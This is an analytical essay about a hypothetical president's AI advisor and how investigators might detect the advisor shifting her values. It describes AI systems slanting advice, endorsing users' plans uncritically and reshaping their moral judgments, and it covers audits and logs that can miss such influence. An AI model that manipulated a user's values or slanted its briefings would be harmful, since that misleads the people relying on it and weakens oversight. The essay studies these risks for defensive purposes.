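If half of the advisor's effect carries over to the leader's unadvised decisions, the test needs about 706 decisions, or nearly seven years at two a week. If all of it carries over, the gap between advised and unadvised decisions disappears, even though she has drifted as far as the advisor could move her.

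The table also shows that a large gap is a poor sign of drift. If none of the advisor's influence carries over, Dolan is as restrained as ever when she decides alone. The random test measures only the influence that disappears when the advisor is absent, so it doesn't measure value drift, which persists.

An investigator can learn more from the same test by starting it on the day Dolan first uses the advisor and tracking both approval rates over time. If the war is hardening her, both rates should rise. If the advisor is changing her values, the rate with advice may jump early and then level off, while the rate without advice slowly climbs toward it. The war alone probably wouldn't produce that pattern. The sample would again be small, because she would make only about 26 decisions in the first three months, 13 in each group.

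Experiments have found carry-over. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved toward the confidence an AI advisor expressed and stayed there when they later made decisions without the advisor. They also cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values that still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

A long break from the advisor would give short-lived influence time to fade. The length needed depends on how much of that influence survives each day. If 90 percent does, only 4 percent is left after 30 days. If 99 percent does, 74 percent is left, and an investigator would learn very little from a month off. The timing matters too. If Dolan takes her break during a ceasefire and approves fewer strikes, the ceasefire is the more likely reason, so it would be better to schedule several breaks at random times during her term.

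If her approval rate falls during the breaks and rises again afterwards, that is good evidence that the advisor was keeping it up. If it doesn't fall, the advisor may still have caused the change, as an experiment on the social network X illustrates. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to see posts either in the order an algorithm chose or in order of time. Seven weeks with the algorithm shifted opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction among people who had been using the time-ordered feed, but seven weeks without it had no comparable effect on people who had been using the algorithm.

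An investigator who had only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it didn't influence anyone's politics. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. The experiment doesn't prove that this is the whole reason, because users were already on one feed or the other when it began, and the two groups may have differed in how easily their opinions changed. A similar process could easily affect a president. If the advisor helped Dolan choose a hawkish security chief in her first year, that chief would still brief her every morning during the break from the advisor.

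### Leaders and ministers who never used the advisor

Other people can show how much Dolan might have changed anyway. Rahman and colleagues estimated the effect of each chatbot with a *difference of differences*:

effect = (after − before, with the chatbot) − (after − before, without it)

In their experiment, the second part came from people who only read a fixed text. For Dolan, it could come from ministers who attend the same security briefings but don't use the advisor. Suppose that on the cards from her baseline, she approved 20 percent of the strikes in her first month and approves 55 percent now. Over the same period, the average for six of these ministers rose from 30 percent to 45 percent. The estimated effect of the advisor is (55 − 20) − (45 − 30) = 20 points. It doesn't matter that the ministers approved more strikes to begin with, as long as Dolan's approval rate would have risen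 by the same amount as theirs without the advisor.

That assumption is hard to defend, because a president who signs the orders and meets the widows may harden faster than a finance minister who hears about the war once a week. Other heads of government have more similar jobs but fight different wars. Rahman and colleagues could assign people to chatbots at random, whereas Dolan chose to use one, perhaps because she was already losing patience with her cautious staff. If the ministers read memos that she drafted with the advisor, some of its influence will reach them too, and the subtraction will remove that part from the estimate.

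Even if the comparisons were perfect, Dolan is only one person, and people change by different amounts. Suppose the ministers' individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points. For her change to stand out from those of six ministers at the usual 5 percent level, it would have to differ from their average by about 2.57 × 12 × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ 33 points, well above the 20-point estimate. Adding more ministers hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number, the threshold would be about 1.96 × 12 ≈ 24 points, because data on other people can't show where in the range of individual changes Dolan would have fallen without the advisor.

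The method is more useful for finding out how an advisor affects leaders in general. If 40 heads of government adopted the same product at different times, and their decisions became an average of 10 points harsher soon afterward, an investigator would have good reason to suspect the product but could not tell which of the 40 it had changed.

### Predicting what the earlier Dolan would have decided

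A model fitted to Dolan's early choices would avoid the need for similar people. The investigator would give it the facts of a decision she faces today, and it would predict what she would have done in the first month. Bioethicists have proposed a similar tool, the *patient preference predictor*, for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. It would use the choices of similar people or the patient's own writings to estimate which treatment the patient would have chosen. Unlike these patients, Dolan can contradict the prediction, and if she does, either she has changed or the model is wrong.

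How often such models are wrong depends heavily on what they predict. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each person's interview and survey answers to predict their other answers. On the General Social Survey, which asks about politics, religion and family, it was right 72.8 percent of the time. Predictions from demographic facts alone were right 60.4 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5 percent of the time, so the model came fairly close to the best accuracy anyone could expect.

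The interview-based model was much worse at predicting what people would do with real money than at predicting their survey answers. In economic games that tested generosity and trust, its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 when the model had only demographic facts, and 0.28 when everyone was predicted to make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives are involved. Dolan's decisions about air strikes are more like choices in the games than answers to the survey.

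Another set of models shows how a good score can mislead. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, which researchers can use to build "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. The twins predicted unseen answers 87 percent as accurately as people repeated their own. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared them with their twins.

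| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 |

Accuracy here measures how close a prediction is to the person's answer on the answer scale, so even random answers score well. The hundreds of extra questions improved accuracy by an amount that chance could explain. They helped somewhat in ranking people, but the average correlation between people and their twins was still only about 0.20.

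A model can also predict the average correctly without predicting how any individual differs from it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling a model's predictions among the participants would leave the group results unchanged. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 twins and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but contained little information about who differed from the average. An investigator studying one person needs that individual information more than the average.

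The evidence closest to Dolan's case is the least encouraging. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each and then gave them 25 dilemmas in which values conflict. A model that read the full interview predicted 40.0 percent of the answers, compared with 39.2 percent when it had no information about the person and 40.7 percent for always choosing the majority's answer. In 85 percent of the errors they examined, a separate AI model found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's actual choice. The interviews did help predict personality types. Su and colleagues conclude that the interviews reveal traits, but not the rules by which people decide.

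Dolan's baseline should predict her decisions better than an interview would because it contains actual choices about strikes. Park and colleagues also found that surveys were best at predicting attitudes, probably because survey questions are about attitudes. But the prediction would become less reliable as her new decisions became less like the old ones. The models of people's kidney choices lost accuracy within two weeks for the least consistent participants.

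Suppose the model correctly predicts 73 of 100 held-out early decisions and 60 of the leader's 100 most recent ones. A fall of 13 points is about the most that chance would normally produce. As with changed answers on the cards, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. If the early errors went both ways, but in 32 of the 40 recent errors she approved a strike that the model predicted she would refuse, she has probably become harsher, or her cases have changed in a way the model doesn't capture.

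Building Dolan's twin on the same language model that advises her creates a further risk, because the twin may share the advisor's leanings. A language model with too little information about a person tends to give its own typical answers. If her values then moved toward the advisor's, her choices would match the twin's more often, and the investigator would conclude that her values hadn't changed. A simple statistical model fitted only to her choices would be safer, even if it were less accurate.

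### Which Dolan to compare her with

A model of Dolan's first-month choices predicts what she would do if she had stayed the same, but she would have changed with or without the advisor. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem for systems that choose videos and posts. It proposes comparing a user's preferences with two reference paths. One keeps the user's initial preferences fixed, and the other follows *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would have happened without the system's influence.

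Ideally, natural shifts would be those of a user who could see all the content there is and choose freely. Since no such user exists, Carroll and colleagues use the preferences someone would develop if the system showed them content at random. They call changes that they trust not to be harmful "safe" and measure how far the actual changes depart from them. Over all the items a user chooses, they add up

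distance = value of the item by the user's actual preferences − value of the same item by the safe preferences

The distance is large when people have come to love things that they would otherwise have disliked.

The same calculation works for Dolan. Suppose she approves a strike that will save 20 more lives than the next best option and kill 5 civilians. Its value to her, in lives saved, is 20 − 5w, where w is the number of lives that must be saved to justify each civilian death. Today her w is 2, so the value is 10. In her first month w was 10, which would make the value −30, so the distance from her initial values is 40. But suppose that without the advisor, two years in office would have lowered w to 6. The strike would then be worth −10, and the distance from those values is 20, so half of her apparent drift would have happened anyway. The difficulty in attributing drift to the advisor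 is finding out what w would have been without it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated users over ten steps. One system tried to maximize engagement at the next step only, where engagement means how much users valued what they chose. A second tried to maximize engagement over the long run. A third did the same but lost points when its recommendations would have suited the reference preferences badly.

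| System | Engagement by actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Distance from natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-run system produced the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. Their choices were worse than nothing when judged by the preferences they would have developed naturally. The penalty removed most of this effect but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Users of the penalized system chose things that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones, which makes the distance from initial preferences slightly negative. This distance therefore measures how badly someone's choices fit their former preferences, and is not a distance in the ordinary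 sense.

Nobody can observe a person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model still ranked the penalized system above the long-run one, but it badly underestimated the shift, putting the long-run system's distance from natural shifts at 3.53 instead of 8.58. If Dolan's investigator used a similar model and it estimated that she had drifted only a little, the result would not be very reassuring.

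The simulation shows that the measure can detect manipulation, but not how often real systems manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users so that some preferences made them more predictable, which gave the system an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. They also had 7,500 simulated histories to learn from, whereas there is only one history for Dolan. Random recommendations have no good equivalent for a president, because an advisor that raised considerations at random would be useless. "Natural" change would therefore have to mean the change she would undergo with ordinary human briefings, which have their own slant.

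In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) deliberately leave this choice open. They suggest that the right comparison might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For any chosen comparison, they propose two limits on an AI system's influence, both based on the gap at each moment between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and with the alternative. The sum of these gaps must stay within a budget, and no single gap may exceed a maximum. When preferences are unobservable, they suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation, which Dolan's cards provide.

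If she would approve 70 percent of the strikes on the cards with the advisor and 50 percent without it, the gap is 0.2. If the gap stays at 0.2 for ten months, it uses up 2.0 of the budget, even if she stopped changing after the first month. Counting the gap every month makes sense for a president, because she keeps making decisions about strikes for as long as her priorities are altered.

Kanwal and Tran intend the other limit to control how fast preferences change, but as written, it limits the size of the gap. With a maximum of 0.25, the advisor could move Dolan by 0.24 in a week without breaking the rule, while a change of 0.26 over ten years would break it. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows each month. Kanwal and Tran also leave the size of the budget and the maximum open, because how much influence is too much is partly a moral question. The proposal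 clearly defines what an investigator should estimate, but does not yet provide a way to estimate it for one person.

### Advice that changes only beliefs

In all of these comparisons, an advisor that has only changed Dolan's mind about the facts can look like one that has changed her values. If it tells her that a commander is planning a massacre, she will accept more civilian deaths in a strike on him than she wrote down before the advice. The weight of advice will be high, as it should be if the information is true.

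The leader can distinguish a change in her values from a change in her beliefs by writing down two numbers before and after each consultation: how many lives she thinks the strike will save and how many civilian deaths she would accept. Suppose she starts with 40 lives and a limit of 4, so she requires 10 lives saved per civilian death. If she ends with 70 lives and a limit of 7, she still requires 10, and only her belief has changed. If she ends with 40 lives and a limit of 7, her requirement has fallen to about 5.7. She might adjust her estimate of the lives saved to justify a limit she had already chosen, so the investigator should also get an independent estimate from an intelligence officer who doesn't know her limit.

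A false belief, like a changed value, can carry over into decisions made without the advisor. Once the advisor has convinced Dolan that every commander is worth 100 lives, she will approve deadlier strikes whether or not she consults it that day. Randomly withholding the advice would show no gap between her advised and unadvised decisions, and a break from the advisor wouldn't restore her old limit. An investigator could mistake this for complete value drift, although a single honest briefing might correct her belief.

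Kanwal and Tran treat this as a separate kind of harm. Their rule is that an AI system should not increase the errors in the factual beliefs on which a person's preferences depend, and it doesn't cover moral disagreement. For forecasts, they suggest scoring rules such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If Dolan gives an 80 percent chance that insurgents will attack a town within a month and they don't, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, where lower is better. If her scores get worse after she starts using the advisor, and her generals' scores for the same towns don't, the advisor may be misleading her. This works for forecasts of attacks, but not for the belief that matters most in approving a strike, because nobody can check how many people the commander would have killed once he is dead.

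## Keeping and auditing records of the advisor's conversations

If Dolan's decisions harden over two years, an investigator could use a complete log of her conversations with the advisor to see what it told her in that time. The log might show that the advisor kept steering her toward strikes, or that it hardly discussed them, in which case something else probably changed her. But a log only records what a leader was exposed to, which is a poor measure of how much she changed. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the number of words participants received from a chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted.

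### What a useful log contains

Saving the questions and answers is not enough, because much of what shapes an answer never appears on the leader's screen.

| What to keep | What an auditor could not tell without it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt | Whether Dolan asked for a one-sided answer |
| Every answer, including ones she rejected | Whether she kept asking until she got the answer she wanted |
| Model version and settings | Whether the advice changed when the company updated its software |
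| System instructions (standing orders from the company or her staff) | Whether someone told the advisor what to emphasise |
| Stored memory (the advisor's notes on her from earlier conversations) | Whether the advisor has been adapting its answers to her |
| Documents the advisor retrieved | What it read and left out |
| The decision that followed | Whether the conversation preceded anything she did |

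Suppose one of Dolan's morning notes opens with "three options for striking the commander". An auditor with only the prompt and the answer would blame the model. With the system instructions, the auditor might find that someone in her security chief's office had added the line "lead with military options". Or the cause could be in the stored memory. Dolan once cut a briefing short because she was late for a flight, and the advisor noted that she dislikes long passages on casualties. It has kept those passages short in the eighteen months of briefings since.

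A person has to link the conversations to decisions. A clerk can number each decision and note which conversations came before it. If Dolan records her provisional answers before she consults the advisor, they belong in the same file.

A log of the leader's own conversations also leaves out AI that other people used on her behalf. In an October 2026 letter to Donald Trump, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) recount how the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship that an intelligence report had linked to a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. If the report had reached the president, a log of his own chats would not have shown that a chatbot was involved. Staff would therefore have to label the documents they prepared with AI and name the product they used.

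### How chained hashes reveal tampering

A published hash can seal a single file, such as Dolan's baseline. A log grows every day, so its hashes have to form a chain in which each one depends on all those before it:

new link = hash of (previous link + hash of the new entry)

1. When a conversation ends, the software computes the hash of the whole entry, including the model version, instructions and documents.
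2. It joins this hash to the previous link and hashes the two together, which produces the new link.
3. Every evening, it sends the latest link to several outsiders, such as a court, a university and the opposition's lawyers. The link is a short code that reveals nothing about the conversations.
4. An auditor who opens the log later recomputes every link from the beginning and compares the results with the codes that the outsiders kept.

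Suppose Dolan's security chief deletes a sentence from Tuesday's conversation. This changes the entry's hash, which changes Tuesday's link and every link after it. He could recompute the links to make the log consistent, but they wouldn't match the code that the court received on Tuesday evening, which he can't alter. The same check exposes a conversation that he removed or inserted. It also helps to date the tampering, because everything up to the last matching code is intact.

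The chain uses each entry's hash rather than its text, so officials who lawfully remove a secret passage can keep the entry's original hash, and the rest of the chain can still be checked. Each entry should also include a long random number. Otherwise, someone with the hash of a very short entry could guess its text and check the guess by hashing it.

The chain can't reveal a change that someone made before the evening deposit or a conversation that nobody logged. The company that runs the advisor could report how many sessions the president's account held each day, without their contents. If the company counted nine sessions and the log has seven, two are missing. The company's count would not include sessions she held on a different product.

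### Classifying each conversation

An auditor with thousands of conversations needs a way to sort them. In the largest attempt so far, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. As an example of the second, they describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person cares about the forest but, while talking with an AI system, is unknowingly pressured to accept that economic needs should come first.

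A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential*. In their definition, value judgment distortion potential occurs when users delegate moral judgments, and their understanding of their own values, to the AI system. They rated it on four levels, which for Dolan might look like this:

| Level | What happens in the conversation | A version for Dolan |
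|---|---|---|
| None | The AI system helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives | She asks what the villagers and the army would each say about a strike |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps authority | She asks once whether ten deaths seems too many |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong | She asks about each strike whether approving it would make her a bad person |
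| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | She writes that she trusts nobody else's view of what is right |

One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for value judgment distortion. Of the three types, severe potential was most common for reality distortion, in which the AI system might, for example, confirm a delusion. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about society and culture, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

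In conversations where the researchers found moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion, users had nearly always asked the AI system for its verdict, and they rarely pushed back. The system most often judged someone's character. Many of these conversations were about romantic partners, but one group included conversations about public figures and plans against opponents, both of which a president discusses every day as part of her job. The system gave verdicts on the public figures and enthusiastically supported the plans.

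Users also seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three types. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that a distorted value judgment or action had actually occurred, and those signs often included regret. Dolan's satisfaction with her advisor would therefore not be reassuring either. But people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer.

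Training AI models to earn such ratings might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Choosing its highest-scoring answers did not much change the rate of disempowering answers. Even a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless may therefore do little to discourage them.

The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

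Sharma and colleagues looked at each transcript alone, which is the bigger problem for detecting drift. Privacy restrictions prevented them from following one person across conversations, so they could not see any slow change. They found no case in the 1.5 million conversations in which value judgment distortion had demonstrably occurred, but they could have found one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. They warn that small instances may compound, perhaps without the person realising.

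If Dolan has five conversations a day for two years, she will have about 3,650. At the rates seen among ordinary users, between zero and four of those would be severe. Her values could still change a lot over the rest. The neutral chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment closely matched the description of "none", yet they briefly shifted people's values. Classification can show that a leader has begun to hand over her moral judgment, but it would miss a leader who argues with her advisor every morning and slowly comes to see things its way.

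### Measuring slant over months

An advisor's answers can be fair individually but unfair taken together over a year. Rahman and colleagues point out that even a model that presents both sides selects which considerations to raise and how much attention to give each.

Suppose Dolan's advisor lists five considerations whenever she asks about a strike. The most balanced list possible has three on one side and two on the other. If the advisor has no slant, the majority should favour a strike about half the time. Over 200 strikes, chance would normally produce between 86 and 114 lists that favour approval. If an auditor counts 130, the advisor or something in its inputs is slanted toward strikes, even though no single list looks biased.

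Slant like this might not cancel out over time, because a model's selection can be very consistent. Rahman and colleagues' experiment measured how similar texts were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Replies from the same model to different participants about the same dilemma scored 0.88 to 0.90, while the participants' own messages scored only 0.49 to 0.56. The models were thus repeating much the same material to people who wrote quite different things, although every conversation began with the same fixed question.

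A count of arguments can't show whether the facts justified the lean, since most of the proposed strikes may have been well founded. So the auditor also needs the documents that the advisor read. Suppose that over six months, officers' reports contained 400 statements about harm to civilians and 400 about threats from insurgents. If the morning notes included 120 of the statements about harm and 280 of those about threats, the advisor kept 30 percent of the former and 70 percent of the latter. The auditor should also record where in the note each statement appeared, since a busy president may not read to the end. Former officers could read a sample of the same reports and mark what they would have told her. If they also keep 30 percent of the statements about harm and 70 percent of those about threats, the advisor is no more slanted than the people it replaced.

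Part of the slant may come from Dolan. Suppose she asks 100 questions, 50 neutral and 50 already leaning toward force, such as "How do I justify this strike?" The advisor's answers favour force on 26 of the neutral questions and 45 of the leaning ones. That means 71 percent of the answers favour force, but almost all of the imbalance comes from how she asked. The advisor is mostly reflecting her own inclination, though that can still cause her values to drift.

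Software updates can help the auditor distinguish the advisor's influence on Dolan from the war's. If the lean of the advisor's answers to neutral questions jumps from 52 to 68 percent in the week the company replaces the model, and the documents and instructions have not changed, the new model is the likely reason. The auditor can then check whether Dolan's provisional answers start to shift in the following months. The war doesn't follow the company's release schedule, so if his answers shift soon after one update and again after the next, the shifts would be hard to attribute to the war.

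### Putting the same questions to other models

An auditor can also give Dolan's logged questions and the same documents to other models. If her advisor recommends a strike in 62 percent of cases and three others recommend one in about 45 percent, her advisor stands out. The auditor has to keep the wording fixed and change only the model. Lee Jae Myung's opponents in Seoul did a crude version of this check when they put their own questions to Gemini, but they changed the wording as well as the model, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the questions.

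Models can also answer the same question differently each time. The auditor should run each question several times on every model, including Dolan's own, and check whether answers vary more between models than between runs of the same model. The auditor should do this soon after the conversation, because companies retire old versions. Only the first question in a conversation gives a clean comparison. Dolan's second question responds to her advisor's first answer, so another model would have to continue from an answer it didn't give.

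Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moved people's values in nearly the same direction. The three directions were only about 10 degrees apart on the circle psychologists use to arrange values, although each was uncertain by roughly 20 degrees either way. An auditor who compared any of these chatbots with the other two would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong. A panel of human advisors with different politics would be a better standard, but it could answer only a small sample of the questions.

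The comparison also creates a security risk, because sending a president's questions about air strikes to three more companies reveals her secrets to them. The government could avoid this by running openly available models on its own computers, but that would exclude the commercial models, which might be the best ones to compare against.

### Tracing the advisor's wording

The log also lets an auditor trace the advisor's language into a leader's speeches and notes. But two texts about the same strike will share words such as "commander" and "village" even if neither influenced the other. To solve this, Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's text with both the participant's own conversation and a *matched* conversation that someone else had held with the same model about the same dilemma.

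They first removed common words such as "the", then calculated

overlap = distinct words in both the person's text and the chatbot's messages ÷ distinct words in the person's text

uptake = overlap with own conversation − overlap with matched conversation

Suppose a speech by Dolan contains 200 distinct words after this step. Her advisor used 90 of them in their conversation beforehand, and the same model used 80 of the 200 in a conversation with a minister about the same strike. Her uptake is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, or ten words that the subject alone doesn't explain.

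In the experiment, average uptake was 0.065 for ChatGPT, 0.068 for Claude and 0.052 for Gemini. That is about three extra words in a text with 50 distinct words. The participants' texts were also closer in meaning to their own conversations than to the matched ones. Participants rarely copied outright. The longest sequence that a text shared with the chatbot averaged about one and a half words, not counting common ones, so software that looks for copied passages would have found nothing.

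An auditor could learn very little from one speech. The average uptake was between 0.41 and 0.50 standard deviations of the differences between people, so an auditor would need roughly 30 to 50 texts for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, assuming Dolan's texts vary about as much as the participants' did. Matched conversations are also harder to find for a president than in an experiment where many people discuss the same dilemma. Several aides who haven't seen the speech could discuss its subject with the same version of the model, using the same documents, and the auditor could take their average overlap.

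The measure also doesn't account for who used a word first. If a participant introduced a word and the chatbot repeated it, the word could count as uptake from the chatbot. A timestamped log would let the auditor exclude words that Dolan had already typed or said in public.

A leader can pick up an advisor's wording without adopting its values, but some words deserve more attention than others. If the advisor starts to call the villagers near the camps "the support population", and Dolan uses the phrase in a speech in March and in unscripted answers by June, she may have stopped thinking of them as civilians. An auditor could ask her how many of the "support population" she would accept as casualties and compare her answer with the limit in her baseline.

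### The dispute over Trump's chatbot records

In the United States, the argument over a president's AI conversations has so far been about whether anyone must keep them. After reports that Trump had consulted Grok about Venezuela, House members Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia sent him a letter dated October 28, 2026. They told him that the prompts he and his staff give chatbots in carrying out their duties belong to the United States, as do the answers.

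The Presidential Records Act gives the United States ownership of presidential records. It defines these as documentary materials that the president, his immediate staff or his advisory offices create or receive in the course of activities that relate to or affect his official or ceremonial duties. The phrase "create or receive" fits chatbot conversations well, because the president creates the prompts and receives the answers. But system instructions and stored memory usually stay with the company, so the president may neither create nor receive them. A White House could therefore follow the Act and still lack the records an auditor needs most.

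Garcia and Raskin also asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on how Trump uses chatbots and on White House policies for preserving, securing and monitoring the exchanges (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s*, 2026). As members of the minority party, they could not compel the briefing. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, The Korea Times reports.

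That reply is a weaker commitment than it seems, because the administration disputes what the law requires. In April 2026, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law issued an opinion against the Act, and the administration now argues that the Act is unconstitutional, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). American Oversight is one of several groups defending the Act in court. In May, a federal judge ordered administration officials to follow the Act for now and to keep their text messages, including those on the encrypted app Signal, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026).

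The administration appealed. It claims that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, not to the American people (Johnson, 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*). At a hearing on October 16, the appeals judges pressed the administration's lawyer on where a president's authority over his work documents would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. If the administration wins, a future president could lawfully delete every conversation with an AI advisor.

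Even if the Act survives, it won't help anyone detect drift while a president is in office. Former National Archives officials told the appeals court that a president keeps full control of his records during his term, and the public normally has to wait at least five years after he leaves to see them. People could still use the records to warn later leaders who use the same product.

Officials outside the White House are subject to different rules. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that these rules cover prompts only in limited cases. They warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use.

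### A British minister's ChatGPT history

In March 2025, New Scientist made public ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, after obtaining the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

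Nothing in these questions suggests that the chatbot affected his values. The episode is more useful as an example of what disclosure law can produce. Kyle's department refused the magazine's first request because his history mixed personal and official use, and released the records only after the magazine limited its request to official ones. That division is sensible for freedom of information, but it leaves a serious gap in detecting drift, since a leader may well discuss what kind of person she wants to be, or whether she can live with a decision, in conversations that she considers private. The government also decides which conversations count as official. And such a release contains only a single batch of questions and answers, without the instructions, memory or months of context that would reveal a slant.

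### Candour, private phones and spoken questions

The administration's case against the Presidential Records Act includes the claim that record-keeping discourages candid advice. In a brief to the appeals court, 25 former senior national security officials, including former CIA directors John Brennan and Michael Hayden, say that in their experience it doesn't. Their account is useful, but it concerns advice that officials gave to presidents. An aide who writes a memo already expects others to read it, whereas a leader questioning a chatbot is closer to thinking aloud, and may be much less willing to do that if an auditor will read the conversation.

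Dolan could respond to logging in several ways, most of which would make the log misleading. She might ask only questions she wouldn't mind seeing in a newspaper, or add a sentence about civilian lives to every prompt. She might also use the official advisor for budgets and her own phone for whatever troubles her. The missing conversations would be a biased sample, because people hide what embarrasses them, and for a president that probably includes her doubts about killing people. An auditor could then find a balanced log because the conversations that mattered took place elsewhere.

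A ban on private devices is hard to enforce against a leader. It may work better to make the logged advisor more useful than the one on her phone, by giving it documents that her phone can't access, and to promise that nobody will read the logs except under rules she accepted in advance. She has to be able to believe that promise, so the rules should bind her opponents as well as her staff.

The log should keep the audio of spoken conversations as well as a transcript, because software can mishear a name and a transcript loses tone. If the advisor sounds confident about one option and hesitant about another, the two may look identical in the transcript. When a visitor puts a phone on the president's desk and everyone asks the chatbot questions, the record is in the visitor's account, not the president's log. A clerk can at least note that the session took place, who was there and which product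 they used.

### Who may read the logs

The log would be even more valuable to a spy than Dolan's baseline, since it contains her questions about current operations as well as evidence of what persuades her. Few people should see it in full. Sharma and colleagues protected their users by having software read the conversations and give the researchers only counts and summaries of large groups. This works well for a million people, but a summary of one president's conversations is still about her, even if the software removes all names.

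An auditor could receive only numbers, such as the monthly share of answers that lean toward force, and ask a judge for permission to read particular conversations when a number crosses a preset limit. Because an auditor appointed by Dolan has reasons to overlook a slant and one from the opposition has reasons to find one, each side could choose an auditor, and the two could rate the same sample separately before comparing notes. Either side would find it hard to dismiss cases where both auditors saw a slant.

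No human could read all 3,650 conversations carefully, so an AI system would do most of the auditing, and it may share the advisor's leanings. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used Claude models to rate conversations with Claude. They checked the ratings against human ones, but such a check helps only with problems the human raters can see. If the advisor and the AI auditor both treat public order as the neutral starting point and civil liberties as a special interest, the auditor will rate a slanted answer as balanced. Using another company's model may not be enough, because the three companies' chatbots influenced people in such similar ways.

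The AI auditor can be tested before anyone relies on it. People of different political views could write 100 deliberately slanted conversations, 50 favouring force and 50 favouring restraint, and hide them among the real ones. Suppose the auditor flags 45 of those that favour restraint but only 20 of those that favour force. It has missed 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, so its failure to find a slant toward force in a real advisor would be weak evidence that there is none. The testers need new examples for each test, and some must be subtle, because an auditor that catches only crude propaganda would miss an advisor that slants its answers by leaving the deaths until the last line.

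## What people close to the leader can notice

A *confidant* is a person close to the principal who knew them before the advisor and can speak to them frankly. Dolan's might be her brother or a friend from her first campaign. Confidants remember the earlier Dolan, whereas her own memory of what she used to think may change along with her views. They also see how she behaves at dinner, at funerals or with a driver who has arrived late, which neither a questionnaire nor a complete log of her conversations with the advisor would show. They are more likely to notice a change in how she treats people than a greater willingness to accept civilian deaths.

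### What friends judge better than the person does

Simine Vazire studied which traits people judge best in themselves and which ones others judge better in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). Her 165 participants rated their own personalities, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each participant. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), Vazire checked the ratings by giving participants an IQ test, watching who took charge in a group discussion, and filming them giving a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. The experimenters looked stern throughout the speech to make it stressful.

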